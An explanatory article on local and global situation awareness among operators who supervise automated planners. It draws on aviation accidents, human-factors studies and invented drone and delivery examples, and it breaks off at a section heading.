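# Local and global situation awareness in automated planning

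## What local and global situation awareness mean

Situation awareness is a person's knowledge of what is present in a changing situation, what it means for the task, and what will probably happen next. Military pilots used the phrase before researchers did. Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, now apply it to flying, air traffic control, ship handling, medicine and power plants. Most of them quote a 1988 definition by Mica Endsley, an American engineer. Her February 2000 talk to the Royal Aeronautical Society, *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, divides situation awareness into three levels: perception of the relevant elements, comprehension of their meaning, and projection of their status into the near future. A pilot who reads the fuel gauge correctly has level 1. A pilot who also sees that the fuel is low for the distance left has level 2, and one who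 works out that the tanks will run dry before the plane reaches the alternate airport has level 3.

In this scheme, awareness informs decisions, which then affect performance, so a well-informed operator can still choose badly and an ill-informed one can get lucky. This matters when interpreting accident statistics. Endsley cites a review of airline accidents from 1989 to 1992 in which situation awareness was a major causal factor in 88% of those associated with human error. But an investigator who infers a lapse of awareness from a wrong action, and then explains the action by the lapse, is reasoning in a circle. Evidence about awareness needs some check on what people knew that does not depend on the outcome.

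### Planners and the people who supervise them

An automated planner is software that generates or repairs a route, a schedule or an allocation of tasks. A person states the goal, the limits and the quantity to keep low, called the cost, and the software searches for a low-cost plan within the limits. Marquez and Cummings built one for astronauts walking on the Moon and described it in *Design and Evaluation of Path Planning Decision Support for Planetary Surface Exploration* (2008). Their program divides the terrain into a grid, assigns a very high cost to ground that a suited astronaut cannot cross, and calculates the lowest total cost of getting from each cell to the destination. In its more automated mode, the user picks one waypoint inside a designated area, and the program draws the lowest-cost path from the start through that point to the destination.

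Cummings, How and colleagues, in *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, say automated planners are faster than people at finding paths and allocating resources under time pressure, but brittle, meaning they can fail to respond to unforeseen events. So a person usually stays in charge, in a role called supervisory control. Cummings and Brzezinski (2010), in *Global vs. local decision support for multiple independent UAV schedule management*, describe a supervisory operator as someone who manages the mission and leaves the flying to the machines. In their simulation, one person oversees four drones on pre-planned missions. The operator still arms and fires the weapons at scheduled times, reroutes drones around new threats, and decides which drone should take a new target.

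How much of a decision the machine makes can vary a great deal. Researchers usually describe it with a ten-step scale that goes back to Sheridan and Verplank's work on undersea robots in 1978. Marquez and Cummings give it in this form, slightly shortened:

| Level of automation | What the machine does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
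| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person |

These levels of automation are unrelated to the three levels of situation awareness. A level of automation describes a single decision more naturally than a whole job. For example, within one plan, the user of the Moon planner chooses the waypoint unaided, while the planner suggests the path on either side of it, which is level 4. Endsley's own ten-step scale goes further and assigns four roles separately to the person, the machine or both: monitoring, generating options, selecting one, and implementing it. This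 separation matters because, in the research she summarises, people performed better when the machine took over implementation and worse when it helped to generate the strategy.

The out-of-the-loop problem is that people intervene more slowly or less well after automation has been doing a task than they would if they had been doing it themselves. *Tactical Display for Soldiers* (National Research Council, 1997), a study of helmet-mounted displays for American infantry, attributes this partly to rusty manual skills and partly to lost awareness of the situation. Operators who have lost track are slower to notice problems, and then need extra time to understand the situation before they can take over.

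### Knowing the parts and knowing the whole

A person can be out of the loop about some things and well informed about others. Endsley's talk explains this difference more clearly than most of the literature does, using the 1995 crash of a Boeing 757 on approach to Cali, Colombia. The crew was using a flight management system, the cockpit computer that stores a route as a series of waypoints and steers the aircraft along it. After accepting a late change of runway, they asked to fly by way of a beacon named Rozo, which their chart marked with the letter R, and they entered R. In the computer's database, R meant Romeo, a beacon near Bogotá, so the aircraft banked left, away from Cali. The crew took more than a minute to notice and spent several more trying to work out what had happened. Then they turned back towards Cali, still descending. They knew their altitude, but nothing indicates that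 they knew how close the terrain was. The display showed the sideways path very clearly but gave no terrain heights.

Endsley concludes that the system supported local awareness well but global awareness poorly. Local awareness "supports one goal", in this case following the line on the screen. Global awareness "supports understanding across goals", including which goal should be active at the moment and how to switch quickly to another. Endsley was interpreting a single accident after the event, and nobody could ask the crew what they knew, so the case is better as an illustration of the distinction than as evidence for it.

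The same distinction applies to a plan with many parts. A sub-plan is the part that covers one vehicle, one route segment or one sub-task. A coupling is a dependence between sub-plans, for example through a shared resource, a deadline or a priority. Local awareness is correct knowledge of one sub-plan, such as one vehicle's route or arrival time. Global awareness is correct knowledge of how the sub-plans interact and whether the whole plan will meet its goals, and it consists mostly of knowing the couplings. The distinction also applies to a single vehicle. At Cali, one aircraft's route and descent no longer matched.

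It is tempting to equate local awareness with level 1 and global awareness with level 3, as if perceiving were always about details and projecting always about the big picture. A small invented case shows why that fails. A depot runs six vans and has one loading bay, and every load has to catch a ferry at 17:00. Van 3 had the bay from 14:00 and is running late. The operator might know any of the following:

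| | Local: van 3 alone | Global: the day's plan |
|---|---|---|
| **Level 1, perception** | Van 3 is twenty minutes behind schedule | Vans 3 and 5 both claim the bay at 14:20 |
| **Level 2, comprehension** | The delay leaves its driver enough working hours to finish | The clash matters, because van 6 cannot leave for the ferry until van 5 has unloaded |
| **Level 3, projection** | Van 3 will reach the bay at 14:20 | If van 3 goes in first, van 6 will miss the ferry |

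An operator could know everything in the left-hand column, for all six vans, and still not have noticed the clash. The reverse is also partly possible. An operator who saw a warning light for the ferry deadline would know that the whole plan was in trouble, but not which vans were responsible. This is some global awareness, but it is limited because it covers the outcome and not the interaction. The two columns are also connected, because a wrong belief about when van 3 arrives will spoil any forecast about the ferry that depends on it.

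The row a fact belongs in depends partly on how the screen displays it. In the drone simulation, the operator is the scarce resource, and two targets conflict when they require the operator's action at the same moment. Cummings and Brzezinski redesigned the timeline to circle conflicting targets with dashed lines, so the operator can perceive the conflict directly. Without those lines, the operator has to compare four timelines to infer the conflict, which is closer to comprehension.

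### Other meanings of "local" and "global"

Neither "local" nor "global" has a standard definition in the literature. The National Research Council distinguishes them largely by geography. Global awareness covers a soldier's position within a broad area, the movements of other units and the current orders from headquarters, while local awareness covers the target, the ground and the enemies close by. The position of one distant platoon would then be global knowledge, although the planning definition makes it local because it concerns one part and no interaction. Cummings and Brzezinski apply the words to displays. Their local display shows how delaying a target would affect one drone's schedule, and their "quasi-global" display shows the effect on all four. Marquez and Cummings use the number of questions each participant answered correctly as a "global measure" of awareness, meaning only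 an overall score. The questions covered things like the position of the sun and its effect on path cost. The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, the best-known test in the field, does not specifically test global awareness either. Readers who see "global" in a study's title or abstract therefore need to check what the researchers asked people before drawing any conclusion from the word.

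Global situation awareness is different from global optimality, because a plan can be globally optimal without anyone understanding it. In the Moon planner, the program finds the optimal path on each side of a waypoint, but the whole journey is good only if the user has put the waypoint in a good place. A user may get an excellent journey without knowing why another waypoint would have been worse. Another user may fully understand a mediocre plan, including how its parts affect one another.

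A person can also have a wide view without having global awareness. A map of the whole area shows where everything is, but the distances on it often don't reveal couplings. Two vans at opposite ends of a county can depend on the same ferry. Even when a display shows the couplings, people can fail to grasp them. In the drone simulation, people who used the quasi-global display had to piece together changes on as many as four small diagrams at once, and they scored lower on awareness than people who used the local one. The score did not separate local from global knowledge, so we can't tell which of the two suffered. The result does show that displaying the whole plan doesn't ensure that people take it in.

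Team situation awareness is the third related concept, and perhaps the easiest to confuse with global awareness, since "shared" and "global" both suggest breadth. Josten (2026), in *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, treats it as a state of the team that members maintain by continuing to work together. CNA, an American defence research organisation, describes shared awareness as developing from the parts of individuals' awareness that overlap and are essential to the mission. Both definitions concern who holds the knowledge, whereas global awareness concerns what the knowledge is about, so one person working alone can have it. Five dispatchers who agree on where van 3 is may share only a local fact. Josten also points out that team members do not need identical knowledge as long as what they know is compatible. This is reasonable for coordination, but it allows for a team whose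 members each know part of the situation without anyone knowing whether the parts fit together.

### The worry, and the opposite expectation

A good planner gives the operator a clear and mostly correct picture of each part. The operator no longer works out how the parts fit together, because the software does this (or plans each part separately, in which case nobody does). The operator therefore gradually loses knowledge of how the parts fit, and has no reason to notice the loss, since every route and schedule on the screen looks right. But the operator is there to step in when something happens that the planner cannot handle, and needs that knowledge to do so.

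According to the thesis *The Impact of Automated Planning Aids on Situational Awareness*, operators need good awareness to recognise when they should step in, and allocating tasks to the system may compromise that awareness. Endsley's problem of "false worlds" offers a reason why the loss could stay hidden. On Endsley's account, a clearer local picture gives people less reason to doubt the whole. The cockpit display joins the waypoints that the crew have entered with a bright magenta line, even if the route is wrong or unsafe. A paper chart could expose the error, but people under stress and time pressure are likely to ignore a separate source that takes effort to compare.

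Automation could also improve global awareness. Human attention is limited, and the National Research Council warns designers that gaining awareness of some elements can reduce awareness of others. An operator who no longer has to draw routes might therefore use the freed attention to follow the plan as a whole. In *Effects of Automation on Situation Awareness in Controlling Robot Teams*, Lewis and Sycara reviewed experiments in a setting where, they note, one might expect more autonomy to reduce awareness. When software took over path planning in a foraging task, operators detected targets better. This is evidence against a general rule that automation reduces awareness, but it is weaker evidence about global awareness, because detecting a target means knowing about one place. An operator could become very good at it while losing track of how the robots' tasks depend on one another.

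Optimists and pessimists could both accept the central thesis of *Situational Awareness in the Commercial Aircraft Cockpit*, that awareness takes active attention and inference and uses a significant share of a person's mental resources. Optimists can conclude that a planner frees the resources that global awareness requires. Pessimists will reply that operators made those inferences by working out the routes, and that an operator who stops doing so loses their main chance to discover the couplings. The two sides disagree about where the freed attention goes. It might go to the couplings, to some other detail, or to nothing much.

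## Listing what the big picture consists of for a given job

To assess whether operators have kept the overall picture, an assessor first has to list the facts about the whole plan that an operator in that job must know. There are two established ways to draw up this list: goal-directed task analysis, which starts from the operator's goals, and work domain analysis, which starts from the system the operator works in. Neither separates local facts from global ones, so the assessor has to do that afterwards.

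### An invented example: four drones and one charging pad

In this invented example, one dispatcher supervises four drones, A to D, that carry medical supplies to clinics. The overall goal is for every delivery to arrive by its deadline. An automated planner plans each drone's route separately. B and D both need to recharge on the way, at a pad that takes one drone at a time for 15 minutes, and the planner plans each route as if the pad will be free. If the pad is occupied, an arriving drone lands beside it and waits. A and C do not need the pad.

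| | Drone B | Drone D |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the pad | 14:20 | 14:28 |
| Leaves the pad, if it was free | 14:35 | 14:43 |
| Delivers, if the pad was free | 14:55 | 15:05 |
| Deadline | 15:20 | 15:10 |
| Slack | 25 minutes | 5 minutes |

Each route looks feasible on its own. But B occupies the pad until 14:35, so D waits 7 minutes. D has only 5 minutes of slack, so it delivers at 15:12, 2 minutes late. The dispatcher could prevent this by holding B back and letting D charge first. B would then deliver at 15:18, still in time. The pad would stand empty for 8 minutes while B waited beside it, which would look like a mistake to anyone considering only B.

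### Starting from the operator's goals

Goal-directed task analysis is an interview method. Debra Jones and Mica Endsley explain it in a chapter of Hoffman's *Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis* (2005). It produces a hierarchy, with goals at the top, the decisions that serve each goal below them, and the information that each decision needs at the bottom. The procedure has eight steps:

1. The analyst reads manuals and job descriptions to learn the vocabulary, without settling in advance on what the goals must be.
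2. The analyst interviews experts, preferably one at a time so that a talkative one does not drown out the others, and for no more than about two hours.
3. The analyst sorts the notes into a provisional set of goals. An overall goal usually breaks down into three to six main goals, and these into subgoals.
4. The analyst adds the decisions and the information, at all three levels of awareness where they apply.
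5. The experts review the draft, one part at a time, because the whole thing tends to overwhelm them.
6. The analyst revises it.
7. Both repeat the last two steps until the hierarchy seems complete.
8. A larger group of experts checks the result. The analyst can also watch people at work and follow up whenever someone looks for information that the hierarchy lacks.

Steps 3 and 4 take the most skill. A goal differs from a task in that it stays the same when the equipment changes. Getting supplies to a clinic on time is a goal, whereas calling the clinic is a task that new equipment may make unnecessary. Decisions are phrased as questions, but a question that can be answered with "yes", "no" or a single fact is too small. "Is the pad free?" is only a piece of information. "Which drone should charge first?" is a decision, and to make it the dispatcher needs the charging time and each drone's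 arrival time, remaining flight and deadline.

When an expert names a raw reading, Jones and Endsley advise the interviewer to ask what it is for, and when the expert names something broad, to ask what goes into it. The first question is probably more productive for finding global items. A dispatcher who says "I need D's arrival time" and has to explain why will soon be talking about the pad. Hoffman also includes a general interview form that asks experts more directly for the major elements of the "big picture" they have to keep track of.

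The analysis takes three to ten sessions. Haffaci (2021), who applied it to ship pilotage, calls it a reliable way to extract awareness requirements. Jones and Endsley are more cautious and admit that it involves a fair degree of subjectivity from both analyst and experts. Another difficulty arises when the job already includes an automated planner, because experts can describe only the couplings they have noticed. If the software has been resolving clashes over the pad for years, an experienced dispatcher may never have needed to think about them, in which case the interviews will miss the knowledge the assessor is worried about.

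### Starting from the system

Work domain analysis is less prone to this problem because it describes the system and its constraints before anyone considers who does what. Burns and Vicente (2001) drew the same contrast between models of the problem domain and descriptions of how people perform a task. *Work Domain Analysis* (Naikar, Hopcroft and Moylan, 2005) sets out a nine-step procedure, illustrated with an ordinary home. The analyst first settles the purpose of the analysis, the project's constraints, the boundaries of the system, the kinds of constraint that govern it, and the sources of information. The analyst then produces three successive drafts of a grid and validates the result.

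One axis of the grid divides the whole into parts, for example the fleet, a single drone and its battery. The other has five levels of abstraction, which would look something like this for the drones:

| Level | Drone service |
|---|---|
| Functional purposes | Medical supplies reach the clinics in time |
| Values and priority measures | Minutes late, urgency of each load |
| Purpose-related functions | Delivering, keeping the drones charged |
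| Object-related processes | Flight drains a battery; the pad recharges one in 15 minutes |
| Physical objects | Four drones, one pad, the clinics |

Links between the levels show which means serve which ends. An analyst who follows them up from the pad finds that drones B and D both need it to charge, and that on-time delivery depends on both of them charging. The analyst can see that the two drones are coupled even if they have never clashed. *Using work domain analysis to evaluate the impact of technological change* (2011) uses such links to connect changes in single components to the purpose of the whole system.

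The result depends heavily on where the analyst draws the boundary. If the analyst leaves out the pad because another department owns it, the grid won't include the most important coupling in the example. The method has also been hard to apply consistently. Naikar and colleagues complain that the two standard textbooks offered little more than hints on procedure, and that many analysts seemed to define the levels of abstraction differently.

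Goal-directed task analysis is the natural choice when experienced people already do the job. Because it is organised around decisions, its items are easy to turn into scored questions later. Work domain analysis suits a job that is new, or about to change so much that nobody has relevant experience. *Using Cognitive Task Analysis to Define Human Interface Requirements for First-of-A-Kind Systems* presents a related technique for process plants with no close existing equivalent, which breaks a system down into goals and means. The Moon planner described earlier also came out of a work domain analysis. Márquez (2007) could not interview anyone who had used such a planner on the Moon, so in *Human-Automation Collaboration* she drew on the Apollo moonwalks, the Mars rovers and field excursions in Haughton Crater to work out the inputs, constraints and outputs the software should have.

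A system-based list includes far more than one person needs to keep in mind. *A situation awareness analysis scheme to identify deficiencies of complex man-machine interactions* (van Doorn, Rusak and Horvath) treats required awareness as only a subset of the information a job needs, which depends on the goals, the tasks, the system and the individual. Where there is time for both methods, it makes sense to use the system model to find candidate couplings and the goals to decide which ones matter. *Using multiple cognitive task analysis methods for supervisory control interface design* (Kaber, Segall and colleagues, 2006) combined goal-directed task analysis with a hierarchy of abstraction levels for scientists who supervise automated drug-screening equipment. Experts then judged the usability of the redesigned screens. This supports the combination as a design aid but does not show that the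 combined list was complete.

Lists for real jobs get long. *Information Requirements for MCM and ISR Missions* (Massie, Nehme and Cummings, 2007) presents one for a future ship whose crew would supervise several unmanned vehicles while a special forces team went ashore. It uses a third approach, a hybrid that begins with a written scenario, turns it into flow diagrams of the operator's work, and maps the most complex decisions in detail. The result was 135 information requirements in 15 groups, seven of which the operator needs at all times.

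### Sorting the list

An item is global if answering it requires combining two or more sub-plans or comparing the plan with its overall goal. Otherwise it is local. Massie and colleagues did not sort their list this way, but it is fairly easy to do so. A vehicle's health is local, while the link between a vehicle's schedule and the mission schedule is global, as is the effect that ending one vehicle's task would have on the others. They use "global tasking orders" differently, to mean the assignments an operator follows throughout the mission.

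The drone example gives four items of each kind:

| Local item | Answer | Global item | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| When does B reach the pad? | 14:20 | Which drones need the pad at the same time? | B and D |
| How long is D's flight from the pad to its clinic? | 22 minutes | How long will D have to wait? | 7 minutes |
| How much slack does D have? | 5 minutes | Will every delivery meet its deadline? | No, D will be 2 minutes late |
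| When is B's deadline? | 15:20 | Would every delivery be on time if D charged first? | Yes |

An item's wording can mislead about whether it is local or global. "How long will D have to wait?" mentions one drone, but the answer depends on B. "Who will be on the pad at 14:25?" can be answered from B's schedule alone, although it mentions the shared resource. D's slack is local even though it involves a deadline, because the deadline applies to D, not to the whole plan.

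The assessor should apply the test to the sub-plans before any display combines them. If a new screen shows "D: 7-minute wait", the item becomes easier to answer but is still global.

Some items pass the test but probably don't belong on the list. Answering "How many drones are in the air?" requires all four sub-plans, but the answer doesn't show how they interact. If no decision in the goal hierarchy depends on the count, the item should come off the list. If a decision does depend on it, the assessor can keep the item but should not treat a correct answer as evidence that someone understands the couplings.

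### What an operator is in a position to know

Some items may be impossible for the operator to know with the equipment provided. Moses and Shamo (2013), in *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems*, offer a precise way to find them. In their model, a *global state* is a snapshot of the operator, the machine and the environment at one instant. The operator's *local state* is all the information available to the operator at that instant. (These terms have nothing to do with local and global awareness.) Two snapshots are indistinguishable to the operator if the operator's local state is the same in both. Writing *s* for the actual snapshot and *K*φ for "the operator knows φ", the definition is:

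> *K*φ holds in *s* if and only if φ is true in every possible snapshot that the operator cannot distinguish from *s*.

Suppose it is 13:30, no drone has taken off, and the dispatcher's screen lists only planned delivery times, each with a green tick because each route meets its own deadline. In the actual plan, B reaches the pad at 14:20. In another possible plan, B reaches it at 14:05 but takes a longer route to its clinic and still delivers at 14:55. The screen looks the same under both plans, but D will be late only in the actual one, so the dispatcher could guess that D will be late but cannot know it. If the screen also lists when both drones reach the pad, the dispatcher can rule out the alternative and know that D will be late.

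An operator may not know everything that the display makes knowable. Moses and Shamo assume that the display is clear and salient enough, so their definition does not cover a dispatcher who has both times on the screen but never looks at them together. It also treats people as perfect reasoners, who know everything that follows from what they know. To address this, they add a weaker notion of knowledge with three layers. The operator reads facts from the interface, draws automatic conclusions such as which of two numbers is larger, and then makes a single round of deductions from a fixed set of rules. The results cannot feed further deductions. A dispatcher who has to work out first that B blocks the pad, then that D waits, and then that the wait exceeds D's slack might therefore not reach the last conclusion, but one trained in a single rule that covers all three steps would. However, the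 analyst chooses which rules to include, so the model cannot predict what a real dispatcher would work out when busy.

The definition is more useful for showing what an operator cannot know. Moses and Shamo prove that, as long as everything the operator is taken to know is true, a fact that fails the strict definition also fails the modest one. More training or closer attention to the same screen will not help the operator know such a fact. The operator needs a new source of information, even if it is only a phone call to the pad. Their example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that massively overdosed six people between 1985 and 1987. In two of the accidents, the operator corrected the treatment values so quickly that the machine did not register the change and used the old values. The screen showed the new values whether or not the machine had processed the correction, so the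 operator could not know which dose it would give.

An assessor can run this check on every global item before testing anyone. If operators then fail an item they had no way of knowing, the fault lies with the display or the procedures.

### Where lists go wrong

A common mistake is to classify facts as local or global by how much of the map they cover. The positions of the four drones span the whole map, but each position is a local fact. The clash between drones B and D is part of the big picture even though it happens at a single point.

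Another mistake is to list only what the screen shows, which is easy to do because the screen is at hand and supplies an answer to every item. Jones and Endsley warn that this creates an artificial ceiling, and they tell analysts to include the information people would ideally want even if no current technology provides it. A list copied from the screen of delivery times and green ticks would omit the pad, so the dispatcher could get every item right and D would still be late. For the same reason, items that fail the knowability check should stay on the list, marked as gaps in the display.

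People who write these lists can also overlook what the operator has authority to do. If the dispatcher may change the charging order but not a clinic's deadline, the effect of charging D first belongs on the list. Someone else needs to know whether the clinic could tolerate a delay, but the dispatcher needs to know whom to ask and how long an answer takes. Massie and colleagues' flow diagrams account for authority well. When a vehicle needs a new path, their operator checks whether it is under the controller's command, and has to negotiate any change to the timeline with others. In a team, each member may need a separate list. Bolstad, Riley and colleagues, in *Using Goal Directed Task Analysis with Army Brigade Officer Teams*, identified goals and awareness requirements for several officers in a brigade for this kind of reason. Job descriptions are a poor guide to authority, and the surest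 way to find out what operators actually do is to watch a few shifts. A dispatcher who officially only monitors the drones may rearrange the charging order every day.

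## How automating part of a plan can change what the operator understands

After listing the global items, the assessor predicts which of them operators will stop knowing once software does part of the planning. The assessor can use this prediction to decide which questions to ask first. The test results could also contradict it, because several accounts of how automation affects people are plausible and they don't all imply the same scores.

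Most of these accounts owe something to *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about control rooms in industrial plants. Bainbridge pointed out that designers who want to remove the unreliable human still leave people the tasks they cannot work out how to automate. Automating the easy parts of the job can also make the difficult parts harder, partly because the operator loses what she called working storage. An operator who runs a plant by hand remembers the results of earlier predictions and decisions, rather than raw readings, and uses them to make the next ones. This knowledge takes time to build up, so manual operators might come into the control room a quarter or half an hour early to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over suddenly from an automatic system starts without that knowledge and has to act on very little information.

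Planning also produces this kind of knowledge as a by-product. For example, a dispatcher who sets the charging order by hand learns that drones B and D compete for the pad.

### Alternatives that nobody tries

A person who plans by hand tries out versions of the plan and rejects most of them. The rejected versions are informative because each one fails for a reason, often a coupling between parts of the plan. An automated planner searches through far more versions than a person could, but the operator usually sees only the one it selects.

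Operators also lose the habit of sensitivity analysis, which means changing parts of a plan to see how its cost or outcome changes. In the drone example, suppose the dispatcher varies only B's arrival time at the pad, where the first drone to arrive charges first.

| B reaches the pad | B delivers (deadline 15:20) | D delivers (deadline 15:10) |
|---|---|---|
| 14:18 | 14:53 | 15:10 |
| 14:20 | 14:55 | 15:12, late |
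| 14:25 | 15:00 | 15:17, late |
| 14:30 | 15:18 | 15:05 |

A short delay to B makes things worse for D, but a longer one solves the problem because D then gets to the pad first. Few people would guess this from the planned times alone, but a dispatcher who has tried the four versions knows it.

Now suppose a better planner resolves the clash itself by making B wait beside the empty pad until D has charged. A dispatcher who knows every time on the screen could still override the planner and send B onto the pad, which would make D late.

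The loss may take years to show. Bainbridge says this kind of knowledge fades because people retrieve knowledge more easily when they use it often, and develop it only by using it and seeing whether it worked. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. An assessor who tests only veterans soon after a planner is introduced may therefore underestimate the loss.

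Casner (2014) found a similar pattern in a study of manual flying. Pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft fairly well, even when they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and deciding which navigational step came next. The flight computer normally does both tasks for them. Their performance on such tasks was also correlated with how often they thought about something else while the automation was on, although the correlation can't show which caused which. A later section covers an experiment with the Moon planner that tests the loss of exploration more directly.

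### Attention follows the screen

Operators tend to focus on what the tool shows them. If a planner gives each drone its own page, the routes are easy to study, but the clash between drones B and D appears on neither page. Bainbridge advised designers not to make operators switch between displays to learn about abnormal states elsewhere in the process, or to gather the information for a single decision. She also relayed a warning that an interface ideal for normal conditions can hide abnormal ones as they develop. Separate route pages are an example, because they work well when no drones compete for the pad but can hide a conflict when they do.

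Automation bias, which is accepting a machine's proposal without looking for evidence against it, makes this worse. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode*, reviewed earlier research to help organisations decide how much of a task to give to AI. They link high levels of automation to complacency and report that people find it harder to spot and correct the machine's errors as a task becomes more complex. More interdependencies between a task's parts make it more complex, so operators probably catch the fewest mistakes in the plans with the most couplings.

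According to Bainbridge, if a computer makes decisions faster than a person and takes more factors into account, the person cannot check those decisions in real time and can judge only whether they seem acceptable. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), which returns to her paper four decades later, adds that supervisors without the underlying skill would not know what they were looking at or what to look for. The quickest way to judge whether a plan is acceptable is to check locally, by asking whether each route looks sensible.

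### Three hypotheses

All these mechanisms take knowledge away, whereas the optimists described earlier expect the freed attention to go to the couplings. There are thus three hypotheses about what happens when a planner takes over part of the work:

- **Narrowing:** local awareness holds and global awareness falls. Lost exploration and route-by-route displays should have this effect, as long as the screen keeps the details in view.
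- **General loss:** both fall. This should happen when operators approve proposals without reading them, or stop paying attention to the job.
- **Relief:** global awareness rises. Local awareness may hold, or it may fall because the operator no longer needs the details.

The invented scores below show how each might look in a test with equal numbers of local and global questions. The pooled score combines the local and global scores.

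| | Local questions correct | Global questions correct | Pooled score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the planner | 80% | 60% | 70% |
| Narrowing | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| General loss | 70% | 50% | 60% |
| Relief, with some loss of detail | 60% | 80% | 70% |

Someone with only the pooled scores could not tell narrowing from general loss, and in the case of relief would conclude that nothing had changed. This is a problem for nearly all the evidence below, because the researchers did not separate the two kinds of question.

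### What the Cali investigators found

The Cali crash, which killed 159 of the 163 people on board after a mistaken route entry, shows how difficult it is to match a real event to one of these hypotheses. Aeronautica Civil, the Colombian aviation authority, gave four probable causes in its official report:

1. The crew did not adequately plan and carry out the approach, and used the automation inadequately.
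2. They continued the approach despite numerous cues that they should not.
3. They lacked situational awareness of their vertical navigation, the closeness of the terrain and the relative location of critical radio aids.
4. They did not go back to basic radio navigation when navigating with the computer became confusing and demanded too much work at a critical moment.

Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Boeing 757-223 N651AA, Wednesday 20 December 1995* lists two features of the plane's computer among the contributing factors. The computer's names for navigational points differed from those on the published charts, and when a crew chose a direct route to a point, it removed all the points in between from the display. A crew could have used those points to relate the new route to the approach they had planned. The Los Angeles Times article *Crew’s Confusion Is Cited in Colombian Plane Crash*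 reported that the first officer took over from the computer about 11 seconds before the crash, and that the climb fell 200 feet short of clearing the ridge.

Endsley in effect explains the accident as narrowing. But the findings fit general loss at least as well, because the crew had also lost track of where the aircraft was, and a single aircraft's position is a local fact. The findings don't fit relief, because the computer was adding to the crew's work at the time.

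This accident shows that a professional crew using an automated route planner can lose track of their position and not recover it in time. A single accident can't show how often this happens, because crews who notice a wrong entry usually land safely and nobody investigates them. It also can't show that the automation was responsible, since no comparable crew flew the same approach that night with paper charts. The investigators could also only infer what the crew knew.

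### Where the freed attention goes

Some simulator work has tested the relief hypothesis directly. Bainbridge describes an experiment by Johannsen and Rouse (1981) in which pilots reported how deeply they were planning. With the autopilot on, they planned less in abnormal environmental conditions, presumably because the autopilot was dealing with them. They planned more in emergencies involving the aircraft itself, and Johannsen and Rouse suggested that the autopilot had freed them to think about other things. If this holds more widely, an automated planner would help operators think about the problems it leaves to them, but not about the clashes it resolves itself.

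In *Thoughts in Flight*, Casner and Schooler (2014) asked 18 Boeing 747-400 airline pilots what they were thinking about as they flew a simulated arrival into New York's Kennedy airport. The pilots had to cross one waypoint at 16,000 feet and another at 6,000 feet and 250 knots. They could let the flight computer work out when to descend, or do the calculation themselves and set each altitude and speed. Every two minutes, an experimenter asked them to classify their current thought as being about the task at hand, the flight more broadly (such as which approach they might get later), or something unrelated to the flight.

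| | Task at hand | Wider thoughts about the flight | Unrelated thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less automation (24 answers) | 50% | 29% | 21% |
| More automation (120 answers) | 27% | 56% | 18% |

Wider thoughts about the flight were almost twice as common with more automation, and unrelated thoughts were no more common. This seems to support the idea that automation brings relief, but only 24 of the 144 answers came from periods with less automation, so the 29% represents just seven thoughts. The pilots also chose their own level of automation. Casner and Schooler note that pilots may avoid the more automated function when they expect air traffic control to change the altitudes, or when they distrust the computer's calculation because of the wind. A calm stretch of flight could therefore lead a pilot both to use more automation and to think ahead.

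Pilots can also think about the flight without understanding it. The middle category, for example, included thoughts about what to type into the computer later. Casner and Schooler did not test the pilots' awareness, because asking about it might have revealed the study's purpose, but they doubted that pilots had used much of their free time to become more aware. When the descent was going well, 21% of the pilots' thoughts were unrelated to the flight, compared with 7% when they were missing an altitude or speed. The share was 25% when they were not touching the automation's controls and 2% when they were. UC Santa Barbara reports that in a later study of pilots whose job was to monitor the flight, unrelated thoughts took up as much as half the time, and pilots frequently missed events as a result.

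Research on cars has similar findings. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving*, a 2014 review of driving studies, concludes that awareness is worse than in manual driving if drivers use the automation to do other things. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, still describe the findings on partial automation as mixed, with some studies showing a workload similar to that of manual driving. Automation seems to free some of people's attention without determining how they use it. A dispatcher with other duties will probably use it for those duties.

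### What 18 experiments add up to

In 2014 a team led by the psychologist Linda Onnasch published a meta-analysis, a statistical combination of earlier studies, covering 18 experiments. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, summarises its method. Each experiment had to compare different degrees of automation ("DOA") and measure how well people did the automated task, as well as either their awareness or their performance after the automation unexpectedly failed. A system had a higher degree of automation if it did more of the work in a given stage or also took over later stages.

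Overall, people with more automation did better while it worked and worse when it failed. This pattern became known as the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. The evidence on situation awareness was much less clear. Eleven of the experiments had relevant data. As automation increased, awareness fell in five, did not change in four, and rose in two. The average rank correlation was −0.29, where −1 would mean that awareness fell with every increase in automation. This was only just significant on a one-sided test (p = 0.049) and would not be significant on a two-sided test (p of about 0.10). Onnasch's team advised caution about the link with awareness.

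Part of the result also depends on inferring what people knew from what they did. Some experiments asked people questions, but in others the team treated errors, such as following wrong advice from the machine, as signs of poor awareness. The meta-analysis used rankings instead of effect sizes, so it shows the direction of the effect but not how much awareness people lost. The participants were students in all but four of the experiments.

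Two of the 11 experiments in the meta-analysis involved planning for unmanned aircraft, one on routing them and the other on scheduling the operator's work. Neither found that the degree of automation affected awareness. The meta-analysis therefore gives modest support to the view that automation lowers awareness overall. It gives no reason to think that automation narrows awareness rather than reducing it generally, because it did not separate local from global knowledge.

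### The dispute over complex work

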